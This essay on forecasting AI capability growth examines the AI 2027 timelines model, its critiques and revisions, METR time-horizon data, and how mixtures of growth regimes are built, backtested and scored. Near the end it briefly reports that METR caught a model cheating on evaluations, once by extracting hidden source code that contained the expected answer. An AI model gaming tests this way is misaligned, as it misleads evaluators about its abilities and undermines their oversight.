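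titotal also objected to the research feedback built into every regime, including the "exponential" one. The effect is large. With Lifland's median settings, feedback cuts the time under continuation from 77 months to about 40. Switching from continuation to acceleration without any feedback would cut it to 41. A reader who saw a 45% weight on exponential growth would not have guessed that the component included a speed-up as large as the one that defined the acceleration regime. In the RE-Bench method, titotal found that removing feedback made Lifland's median four years later.

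A Reddit user found another odd result by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Before accounting for feedback, starting at the lower horizon adds more than 13 years to the forecast under continuation but only eight months under acceleration. An accelerating horizon would take 44 months to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, but by then each doubling would take about three days, so it would reach ten working years in less than another month. In the mixture, the lower start therefore shifts the continuation component by years and hardly moves the acceleration component, which explains the early peak and the much later median.

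As described earlier, the modellers answered that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time. In a note in his write-up with Jurkovic, Lifland adds that a much lower start should also reduce the weight on acceleration, because the arguments for acceleration are stronger at long horizons. Both adjustments are sensible, but the April model left them to the user. Its weights made sense only near the horizon for which the modellers had chosen them.

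titotal then ran the model backwards. If AI help was speeding up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.1 in 2025, the model's formula implied a factor of about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

Another objection concerned the chart the project published with the AI 2027 story. The chart's curve did not come from the timelines model. For example, it used a speed-up of 15% per doubling instead of 10%. People at the project had cited new AI models landing on the curve as mild support for their forecast.

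### What the modellers conceded and what they kept

The modellers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the chart should have come from the model or been labelled more clearly, but argued that plotting the model's own central path would have made the new results look like stronger support.

They traced the strange result for 2022 to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up from AI help, which is the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. Halfway to a superhuman coder, this gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. That fix, a few smaller ones, and corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

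The modellers continued to defend acceleration and wrote that, after more thought, they should have given it a probability above 45%. They still relied on the two arguments described earlier: that an AI system better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, and that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning. They added that short tasks depend more on many separate pieces of knowledge, so progress on them should be more gradual.

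Lifland supported the first argument with a thought experiment about human programmers who work 100 times faster. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a probability p of finishing a very long task on time. A programmer at 100 times the speed can make 100 attempts, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^100.

This is above 80% whenever p is more than about 1.6%. If p stays above that level however long the tasks get, the fast programmer's 80% horizon is infinite. With a million attempts, p only needs to be above 0.00016%.

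The calculation assumes that a programmer can tell which attempt has succeeded, which is hard on the long, loosely defined projects where the argument matters most. It also doesn't show when the acceleration would start. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though he thinks this unlikely. The conceptual case therefore supports a high weight on acceleration at some point, but gives much weaker support for acceleration starting at 15 minutes.

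### How much weight the data justify

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, argued in 2025 that a superexponential fit to METR's measurements deserves a weight of no more than about 5%. His main reason was that the recent speed-up had a simple, temporary cause. Companies had just begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and they started with so little computing power that they could scale it up quickly at first. Once this training used as much computing power as older methods, its growth would have to slow to their pace.

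Hilton also had a theoretical reason to expect the exponential trend to continue. A system that trains on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the compute. If compute grows exponentially, the horizon should too. He recommended an exponential forecast with wide error bars, based on about as many years of past data as the forecast covers.

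A member of the AI Futures team replied that he agreed with most of this. He said that the data hardly distinguished the two curves and that the weight on acceleration came mainly from the conceptual arguments. He thought it very unlikely that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks would take as much effective compute as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks.

Hilton was not convinced, because combining ten intricate million-year projects into one might be hard in itself. He also doubted that any real system would have an infinite horizon, because a system that is 99% reliable on million-year tasks must be less reliable on ten of them in a row. If the failures are independent, it would complete ten in a row 90% of the time and 22 in a row 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon would be about 22 million years rather than infinite. The AI Futures member said this was his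 main reason for doubting an infinite horizon, but that he was not confident either way.

The 5% and the 45% are therefore estimates of different things. Hilton's 5% is for extending a curve fitted to past measurements, before any feedback from AI research. He thinks such feedback is fairly likely to make growth superexponential eventually. A forecaster who wants a weight for acceleration in calendar time cannot simply use the 5%, because it excludes this feedback, which Hilton considers the most likely route to acceleration.

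Hilton has since found a possible reason to change his mind. In a 2026 post on mathematics, he quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had noticed that each year AI moved up to problems that take a mathematician about ten times as long, from school problems that take five seconds to olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. At that rate, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each, perhaps in 2028. By his account, AI solved one much sooner.

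Hilton would count it as substantial evidence against his argument if a careful study confirmed that horizons in mathematics had grown faster than exponentially. The evidence so far is informal. Companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the similar ones they fail to solve, and a famous problem may happen to suit AI. A reader also pointed out that Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability shows no clear acceleration. Hilton replied that the index could rise steadily while the horizon in human time accelerated, if the later problems take people unusually long.

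### The May 2025 revision

Lifland revised the model in May, a month after its release. The time-horizon method's median moved 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, and the RE-Bench method's median moved 15 months later, to March 2030.

The largest change concerned diminishing returns to research. In the April model, AI help that doubled the speed of software research would double the speed of software progress for as long as the help lasted. In the May version, each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same amount of progress. Each doubling takes more work than the last, so doubling the speed of research speeds up progress only temporarily. This change alone moved the time-horizon method's median 13 months later.

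The second-largest effect came from the schedule described earlier, under which acceleration becomes more likely as the horizon grows. It added five months. Uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software added three, and uncertainty about the 10% speed-up added one. A slightly larger starting share for software subtracted one. The effects add up to 21 months instead of 18, partly because Lifland measured each one separately, using simulations with an error of a month or two.

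When titotal read the new code, he found that about 90% of the simulations would eventually accelerate, most of them only at longer horizons. The total weight on acceleration had therefore roughly doubled from 45%, but the change delayed the median because far fewer simulations now accelerated at short horizons, where a speed-up shortens all the later doublings.

titotal found the delay hard to justify, because the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for an acceleration that has not yet begun. That is right, but it does not affect the conceptual argument about long tasks. The revision in effect gave up the weaker of the two original reasons and kept the stronger.

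### Separating the weights from the other assumptions

A rough copy of the April model shows how much each choice mattered. It uses Lifland's central arrival times of 20, 39 and 89 months from April 2025, and a lognormal spread of 0.5, which corresponds to his range of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. The copy leaves out all other uncertainty, but its median is October 2027, only two months later than the published one, and it gives a 54% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, compared with the project's 55%.

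Each row below makes one change to this copy.

| Change | Effect on the median | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54% |
| Weight on acceleration: 5%, with the rest moved to continuation | 10 months later | 35% |
| Acceleration: each doubling 5% shorter instead of 10% | 5 months later | 45% |
| Starting doubling time: 7 months | 16 months later | 30% |
| Required horizon: a month and a half | 10 months earlier | 78% |
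| Research feedback as Lifland intended it | 8 months later | 41% |
| No research feedback | 29 months later | 18% |

Cutting the weight on acceleration from 45% to 5%, about as large a change as anyone in the debate has proposed, moves the median by ten months. Replacing Lifland's required horizon with Jurkovic's has about the same effect. Removing research feedback, which is part of every regime and so has no weight of its own, moves the median almost three times as far.

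The weights matter more for the chance of very early arrival than for the median. The change in weights that shifts the median by a modest ten months also cuts the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 by more than a third. The smaller disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic has little effect on either measure. Moving five percentage points from acceleration to continuation delays the copy's median by about a month.

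### One parameter instead of three regimes

The AI Futures Model, which the project published at the end of December 2025, replaces the separate growth regimes with a "doubling difficulty growth factor", d. This factor sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. If the first doubling takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the second takes d times that number, the third d² times, and so on.

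The three regimes in the April model correspond to d values of 0.9 for acceleration, 1 for continuation and 1.1 for slowdown. The new model allows any value of d. Lifland's median is 0.92, so he gives a 50% chance that each doubling is at least 8% easier than the last. That alone is more than the 45% he gave acceleration in April.

His forecasts nevertheless became later. With every parameter at its median, the old time-horizon method gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 under acceleration, and the new model gives December 2031. The project attributes the five years to these changes:

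| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years |
| New estimates of various parameters, mostly those that set the growth of the horizon | about 1 year |
| Compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | about 1 year |

The second row includes any effect of the new median for d. In both revisions, the modellers put more probability on acceleration, which by itself would have moved their dates earlier. The dates moved later because the modellers also changed other assumptions in the model.

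The new model's main milestone is an automated coder, a system that could replace a company's whole programming staff. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to account for possible model errors and data shortages. He put the 10th percentile in mid-2027 and the 90th in 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, got 2029 from the model with his own settings and moved it to 2030.

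### Does plain exponential growth mean the 2040s?

METR (2026) put the automated coder between 2028 and 2050, depending on d. A simpler rival model's author gave a similar range, 2028 to 2049. In a discussion with Lifland, he or she linked the 2049 date to d = 1, plain exponential growth.

Kokotajlo got a much earlier date from the same change. With d at 1 and his other settings unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2034, five years later than before. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrives in 2030. Reports that the model gives a date in the 2040s are therefore right only for some settings.

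The difference seems to come from how long each doubling takes. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 26 minutes in August 2025, and the model's median requirement for an automated coder is 125 working years, about 19 doublings away. The horizon would reach that requirement at the end of 2031 if each doubling took four months, and in late 2036 if each took seven. For it to get there only in 2049, doublings would have to take nearly 15 months on average.

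In the model, d = 1 means that every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. If compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly, that increase takes longer to achieve, and the calendar doubling time lengthens. Exponential growth with a constant calendar doubling time does not lead to the 2040s, so the 2049 forecast is a slowdown, although d has the value for continuation.

### The 2026 evidence

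On 8 January 2026, the project corrected an error in its comparison with the old model, which moved its forecast for a superhuman coder slightly later. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had written that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He added that he would shorten his forecast if the horizon kept growing at its recent pace or faster. METR's results since then, up to its November update, show continued fast growth on well-defined tasks and so support an earlier forecast.

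The next table is a rough update, not the project's own forecast. It starts from the 50% horizon of 16 hours that METR reported in May 2026. If the usual ratio of one fifth holds, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours, and it must double 16 times to reach 125 working years. The calculation keeps compute and research growing at their present pace and leaves out any further feedback.

| Difficulty factor d | Arrival if the first doubling takes 4 months | Arrival if it takes 7 months |
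|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 0.92 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 0.96 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 1.00 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 1.04 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 1.08 | 2036 | 2044 |

Small differences in d matter little below about 0.92 and a lot above 1. If doublings get easier quickly, the first few take most of the time, and their length depends mainly on the present pace. If doublings get harder, the last few take most of the time, and a slight change in d compounds over all 16. A forecaster who expects acceleration therefore mainly needs to measure the present doubling time, while one who expects slowdown also needs good estimates of d and the required horizon.

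### What a continuous parameter gains and hides

A continuous parameter lets forecasters choose values between the named regimes. In the April model, doublings could get 10% easier, stay the same or get 10% harder, so a forecaster could not specify that they get 3% easier. In the example above, with a first doubling of four months, d = 0.99 and d = 1.01 give arrival dates only ten months apart. Labeling one acceleration and the other slowdown would make two nearly identical forecasts look like opposites. A continuous parameter also avoids partition dependence, because forecasters don't have to divide probability among a list of categories.

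But a constant d cannot describe a growth rate that changes for different reasons at different times. For example, it cannot delay the start of acceleration, as the May 2025 schedule did. Kokotajlo suspects that the fast growth since 2024 comes from the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning and will fade. A constant d cannot produce such a temporary speed-up followed by a return to the older pace.

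No value of d produces a plateau either, so a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a limit on what current methods can learn cannot include that probability in the model. A list of named regimes would at least have made the omission visible.

A distribution over d is also harder for readers to interpret. Most people can understand and dispute "a 45% chance of acceleration", but few have an opinion about a median d of 0.92. Readers can also easily miss the threshold at d = 1, because a smooth probability curve doesn't mark it. At any constant pace of progress, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date if d is below 1, and never does if d is 1 or more.

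The modellers could keep the advantages of both approaches by sorting the finished simulations into named regimes. With the boundaries suggested earlier, a simulation would count as continuation if the horizon's doubling time at the end of 2028 is between 3.5 and 6 months, whatever the value of d. Each regime's weight would be its share of the simulations, which already include slower compute growth and research feedback. The 2049 forecast would fall under slowdown, and readers could compare the weights with those from a survey or another model.

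## Whether mixtures avoid both anchoring and naive extrapolation

A mixture forecast reduces the error from giving the most weight to the wrong growth regime. It helps little if all its regimes are too slow or all are too fast, and a test on METR's results for 2025 and early 2026 shows how easily that can happen.

### What a mixture guarantees

The case for mixing starts from a short proof. Write pi for the probability that regime i's component gave to the actual outcome, and p for the probability that the mixture gave to it. The mixture adds up the terms wi·pi for all the regimes. None of these terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

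p ≥ wi·pi, and therefore log p ≥ log pi + log wi.

A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so a forecaster who gave the right regime only 10% scores at most 2.3 points worse than one who was certain of it. Certainty about the wrong regime can lower the score far more. A forecaster who is sure that time horizons will level off at 100 hours scores minus infinity if an AI system passes 100 hours.

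The same limit applies to a whole series of results if the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each one. In the formula, p and pi then stand for the probability of the entire series, so the forecaster loses at most 2.3 points in total, however many years the series lasts.

Mixing scenarios also makes it harder to ignore one of them. Someone who expects the trend to continue has to estimate the probability that it will end, and someone who expects little change has to estimate the probability of acceleration. This is useful in forecasting AI because METR's record fits several very different curves about equally well.

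But the proof compares the mixture only with its own components. If the best component gave the outcome a probability of one in a million, the mixture gave it no more than that.

### Combining forecasts in other fields

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, in a paper reprinted in Granger's collected works as *The Combination of Forecasts* (Granger, 2001). The combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Bates and Granger argued that the forecast people would normally discard nearly always contains some independent information, because it may use data that the other ignores or assume a different relationship between the variables. They warned that a different assumed relationship does not guarantee that the combination will beat the better forecast. Growth regimes usually differ in the relationship they assume,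 because forecasters fit all of them to the same record of time horizons.

Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, reviewed 30 comparisons from many fields. Equally weighted averages had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical individual forecast, and the reductions ranged from 3% to 24%. The averages sometimes beat even the best individual forecast, which is harder than beating the typical one.

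The gain depends on how far the errors cancel. Suppose two forecasts are right on average and have equally large errors, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error variance of their average is then

(1 + ρ)/2

times the variance of either forecast. If the errors are unrelated, averaging halves the variance. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging reduces it by only 5%.

Armstrong describes a study of company earnings by Lobo and Nair that shows the same pattern. Combining two forecasts based on analysts' judgement cut the average error by 0.6%, combining two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and combining a judgement with an extrapolation cut it by 5.2%. Mixing several curves fitted to METR's data is much like combining two extrapolations, so a forecaster would probably learn more by adding a component based on something else, such as the supply of computing power.

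The closest study to the AI forecaster's problem is Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam's *Technological Forecasting* (1998). They collected 29 growth models that other researchers had recommended for forecasting how innovations spread or replace older technologies, and sorted them into three classes by when growth reaches its inflection point. On simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of suitable models than the best single model, so they combined models. The combinations tended to forecast better than their components. This supports spreading the weight over several curves in the same class. But for time horizons even the class is uncertain, because nobody knows whether growth will reach an inflection point in a year, in decades or never.

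Breaks in a trend are another reason to combine forecasts. *Forecast combinations* cites a result by Hendry and Clements that, after a sudden shift, a model that had seemed to add nothing may become the best one, while the previous best model fails badly. A forecaster should therefore be slow to drop the slowdown regime just because continuation has fitted better so far.

These findings apply only partly to mixtures of growth regimes. Most of the studies averaged single numbers, so a forecast that was too high could cancel one that was too low. A mixture of distributions doesn't cancel errors this way, so the 12.5% doesn't show how much it would improve a forecast.

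The review reports that equal weights often beat weights estimated from past errors, because a short record gives unreliable estimates. Armstrong cites a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Harvey in which people chose their own weights for four forecasters. They did worse than equal weights when they had poor feedback about each forecaster's accuracy, and better when they had good feedback. People who forecast AI progress get very little feedback, which counts against finely tuned weights.

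Yet giving every growth regime the same weight makes no sense either, because splitting one regime in two would raise its total weight. Each forecast in these studies was a complete attempt at the right answer, whereas a regime is only one of the possibilities a forecast covers. Equal weights are more suitable for combining several people's finished mixtures.

### A backtest from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a little over 11 months later. METR's January 2026 results put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 60 minutes, and its later analysis put Opus 4.6's at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The table shows the horizons a forecaster starting from 60 minutes would have predicted for the date Opus 4.6 was released. Under slowdown, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, and under acceleration, each takes 10% less time.

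| Starting doubling time | Slowdown | Continuation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.0 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 4.5 months | 5.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 3.5 months | 7.7 hours | 9.5 hours | 13 hours |
| 2.5 months | 15 hours | 23 hours | 54 hours |

All three regimes fall well short with either of the two slower starting rates. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, switching from continuation to acceleration raises the forecast by 18%, while shortening the starting doubling time from 7 months to 4.5 nearly doubles it. Acceleration alone would have reached 12 hours from a 4.5-month start only if each doubling had taken about 26% less time than the last. A constant doubling time of 3.2 months gives the same result.

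Evidence for a faster start already existed in spring 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic considered doubling times of 7 and 3.5 months from METR's data, and 2.5 months from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised edition of METR's original paper, also said the trend may have sped up since 2024. A forecast using 3.5 months would have worked well, but one using 2.5 months, the bottom of Lifland and Jurkovic's range, would have been too high by about a factor of two even under plain continuation.

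METR changed its method between the two measurements. Its curve-fitting had included a penalty that made the success curves too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, cutting recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Only the 12-hour figure reflects this correction, not the 60-minute one. The correction affected older models less, and a 10% error in the starting value would move every forecast in the table by only 10%.

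The measurement of Opus 4.6 is a bigger source of doubt. METR's 95% interval, from about 5 to 66 hours, includes the 4.5-month forecasts of 5.8 and 6.8 hours, so only the seven-month forecasts clearly failed. Without the public tasks, the measured horizon is 7 hours and 11 minutes, close to the 4.5-month forecast with acceleration.

The result also depends on which models the forecaster compares. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If the backtest ends with GPT-5.2, the implied doubling time is about 3.7 months. Starting from OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of around 110 minutes in April 2025, raises the 4.5-month continuation forecast for Opus 4.6 from 5.8 hours to 8.2. The forecasts are then closer to 12 hours but still below it.

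At an 80% success rate, the 4.5-month start is too fast rather than too slow, as it was for the other version of the time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, judging from METR's remark that one change to the data would almost double it to more than two hours. Starting from 15 minutes, the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 is 46 minutes with a seven-month doubling time, 86 minutes with a 4.5-month one, and 102 minutes if the doubling time starts at 4.5 months and then shortens.

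Part of this contradiction comes from the shape of METR's success curve. Strong systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forecaster who chose a curve after seeing the results could therefore make the 4.5-month rate look too slow or too fast.

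A mixture that includes uncertainty about the starting rate does much better than the single numbers. Suppose a forecaster in spring 2025 took Lifland's weights, 45% on acceleration, 45% on continuation and 10% on slowdown, and gave each regime a lognormal distribution of doubling times centred on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of roughly 2.5 to 9 months. Without feedback from AI research, this mixture has a median of 6.1 hours for February 2026, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 39 hours and a 28% chance of 12 hours or more.

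Most of that protection comes from the range of rates. With the same range, continuation alone gives a 24% chance of 12 hours or more, so the other two regimes add only four percentage points. With all three regimes but a starting rate fixed at 4.5 months, the highest possible outcome would have been 6.8 hours. Over longer periods the regimes diverge more, so including them widens the forecast more.

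### How extrapolation and anchoring return

A mixture still extrapolates naively if all its scenarios start from the same fitted growth rate, because they then all depend on a single estimate of the current rate. Each scenario should have its own range of starting rates.

Even a good estimate can go out of date quickly. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR estimate in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The index covers only one company's models and doesn't measure time horizons. As an illustration, though, if horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 4.5 months would fall to 2.4 months. A forecaster who had fixed the old rate in every component of a mixture would have had no scenario in which the pace nearly doubled within a year.

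All the components can also rely on the same misleading measure. If each one extrapolates from results on METR's suite, the mixture will miss any slower progress on messier work, such as Naam found at OpenAI, whatever the weights. A forecaster interested in real research could add uncertainty about the ratio of horizons at work to horizons on the suite, and should let that ratio change over time.

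Anchoring usually returns when the mixture gives a large weight to a plateau with a low ceiling. Suppose the forecaster in the backtest had moved 30% of the total weight to a plateau at two hours, one doubling above the February 2025 level, and kept the other regimes in proportion. The median for February 2026 would have dropped from 6.1 hours to 3.8, and the chance of reaching 12 hours from 28% to 19%. With the same 30% on a plateau at 1,000 hours, that chance would have been about 26%, because growth far below a ceiling looks almost the same as continuation.

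A forecaster can repeat this mistake every year by raising the ceiling to just above the newest result. In February 2025, a forecaster could instead have divided the plateau's weight equally among the 11 ceilings from 2 hours to 2,048 hours, each double the last. Barring measurement error, a measured horizon of 12 hours contradicts the ceilings at 2, 4 and 8 hours, so they would have lost weight.

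Anchoring can happen without a plateau scenario, though. A forecaster who averages the fast recent trend with a slow older one can end up close to the older one without noticing, and a forecast made in January 2026 may be an example.

### Forecasters against the results

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that AI systems would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

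After her adjustment, she gave less than a 20% chance to growth at either of the faster trends. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling every four months gives about 49 hours by the end of 2026, and a doubling every 89 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024, gives about 115 hours. Both are above her 80th percentile.

By 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI systems would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. METR's data set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

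Cotra may have corrected too far. According to The Information, METR's November update found that recent models can handle tasks of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast and is well below 100 hours. The comparison is loose, because the account is second-hand, Kinniment and colleagues used new tasks for the update, and Cotra's forecast runs to the end of December. Still, her January median looks too low and her March guess may prove too high, although she knew the measurements and their problems well.

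Cotra also questions whether very long horizons will mean anything. People can usually divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces for different workers. If AI systems could do the same, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a large project is itself a long task. But even partial success could make the horizon rise sharply without any change in the growth of the underlying ability, and a forecaster would have to decide in advance whether to count that as acceleration.

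People have also read too much into single results. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the accelerating model in AI 2027, whose chart showed four hours by the end of the year. The commenter was right to doubt the four hours, since Opus 4.6 reached only a little over one hour the following February. But the chart's curve did not come from the timelines model. The acceleration formula gives about 65 minutes by the end of the year if the horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The GPT-5 result was therefore strong evidence against the chart but much weaker evidence against acceleration.

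In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who made their last forecasts on 31 October. Rose Hadshar later compared some of the results with the inputs of a model by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimated that a large training run already cost $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters' forecasts also implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year from 2024 to 2050, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%.

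The explanations from the tournament suggest status-quo anchoring. One team argued that the cost of training had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and another expected the days of easy money to be over. Others thought spending would keep rising quickly until it reached the limits of technology companies' budgets.

Hadshar then put the superforecasters' own figures into Epoch's model, which estimates when there will be enough computing power for AI to transform the economy. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters' median was 3.75% when the Institute asked them directly. For the experts, the model gave 65%, and their median direct answer was 16%. In the direct question, transformative AI meant a year in which the world economy grew to more than 115% of its previous peak.

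This gap shows that a structured method can keep anchored inputs and still give a very different answer from direct judgement. Growth in spending made the largest difference between the superforecasters' version of the model and Epoch's. The gap does not show which method is more accurate, because the outcome is decades away. The forecasters had not endorsed Epoch's model, and they may have doubted that enough computing power would lead to such growth.

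Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing mixtures with single trends or unaided judgement on AI questions. Such an experiment would be simple to design. Organisers could randomly assign each forecaster to one of the three methods and ask everyone the same questions about results due within a year. They would need many questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

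### How to score a mixture

The log score suits a mixture because a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by stating a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a chance q but states x. The score the forecaster expects is

q·log x + (1 − q)·log(1 − x).

The slope of the expected score with respect to x is q/x − (1 − q)/(1 − x), which is zero only when x equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting q, the probability they actually believe.

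The mixture in the earlier worked example gives a 29% chance that a one-year horizon arrives within two years. The score is log 0.29, or −1.24, if it arrives in that time, and log 0.71, or −0.34, if it doesn't. For a measured quantity, such as the horizon in February 2026, the forecaster takes the log of the probability density at the measured value instead.

Sometimes METR can give only a lower bound, as when it reported "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecaster should then score the total probability assigned to 16 hours or more. A forecast that put 60% on that range scores −0.51 whether the true horizon was 17 hours or 100, so a lower bound provides little evidence about which fast regime is right.

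Calibration is a separate check that requires many forecasts. In the backtest, the 12-hour result falls at about the 72nd percentile of the mixture, which is unremarkable for a single result. Showing that the forecasts were too low would take a long run of reasonably independent results above the 70th percentile.

Even a year of impressive progress can leave the weights almost unchanged. The next table shows the density that each of the three components of the backtest mixture gave to Opus 4.6's horizon, and the weights after updating by Bayes' rule. The density is the probability per doubling at the measured value.

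| Regime | Median forecast | Density at 12 hours | Log score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 6.8 hours | 0.167 | −1.79 | 45% | 44% |
| Continuation | 5.8 hours | 0.174 | −1.75 | 45% | 46% |
| Slowdown | 5.1 hours | 0.167 | −1.79 | 10% | 10% |

Acceleration loses a percentage point even though the horizon grew almost twelvefold in under a year. Each regime can explain this growth with a different starting rate. The first doubling would take 3.6 months under acceleration, 3.2 months under continuation and 2.8 months under slowdown, all within the allowed range of 2.5 to 9 months. Acceleration gives more probability to horizons above 12 hours, but spreads it over much longer horizons too, so it gives slightly less to 12 hours itself. The forecaster should mainly revise the starting rate.

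Using more benchmarks helps less than it seems to. In the LessWrong thread, another commenter pointed out that AI 2027 had implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, while the best systems were at about 75%. This second failure may not be independent of the first, because both tests measured the coding ability of the same generation of models. A delay in one company's release could have lowered both results.

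If n forecast errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as

n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent errors. With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2. A forecaster who did well on all 20 would have little more evidence of skill than one who did well on a single independent question. Nobody has established the actual correlation for AI benchmarks, but it is probably high when the same few models lead on most of them.

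The weights are even harder to test, because only one regime will turn out to be true. Suppose one forecaster gives acceleration 45% and another gives it 20%, and by an agreed date everyone accepts that growth has accelerated. The first forecaster's log score is better by 0.81, equivalent to odds of 2.25 to 1. Even after years of waiting, that would be only modest evidence for the first forecaster's judgement. It could not show that 45% was a better weight than 60%, because a higher weight on the regime that happens always scores better.

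Forecasters also have to agree on the measurement before scoring starts. METR put o3's horizon at 92 minutes in August 2025, according to the same thread, but the revised edition of its paper gives about 110. GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to measure because METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Depending on how METR counts such attempts, the model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours, a gap of at least 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. The same forecast could therefore look much too optimistic or much too pessimistic, so it should state in advance which version of the suite applies and whether cheating counts as failure.

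Forecasters can test a method for choosing weights more quickly than they can test the weights themselves. They could apply the method to the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's cost data, which include solar panels and transistors, using only the records available at each past date, and score the resulting mixtures against single-trend forecasts. Outcomes across these technologies would be far less correlated than results on 20 benchmarks for the same AI models. If the method did worse than a simple trend, forecasters would need a good reason to expect it to do better on AI.
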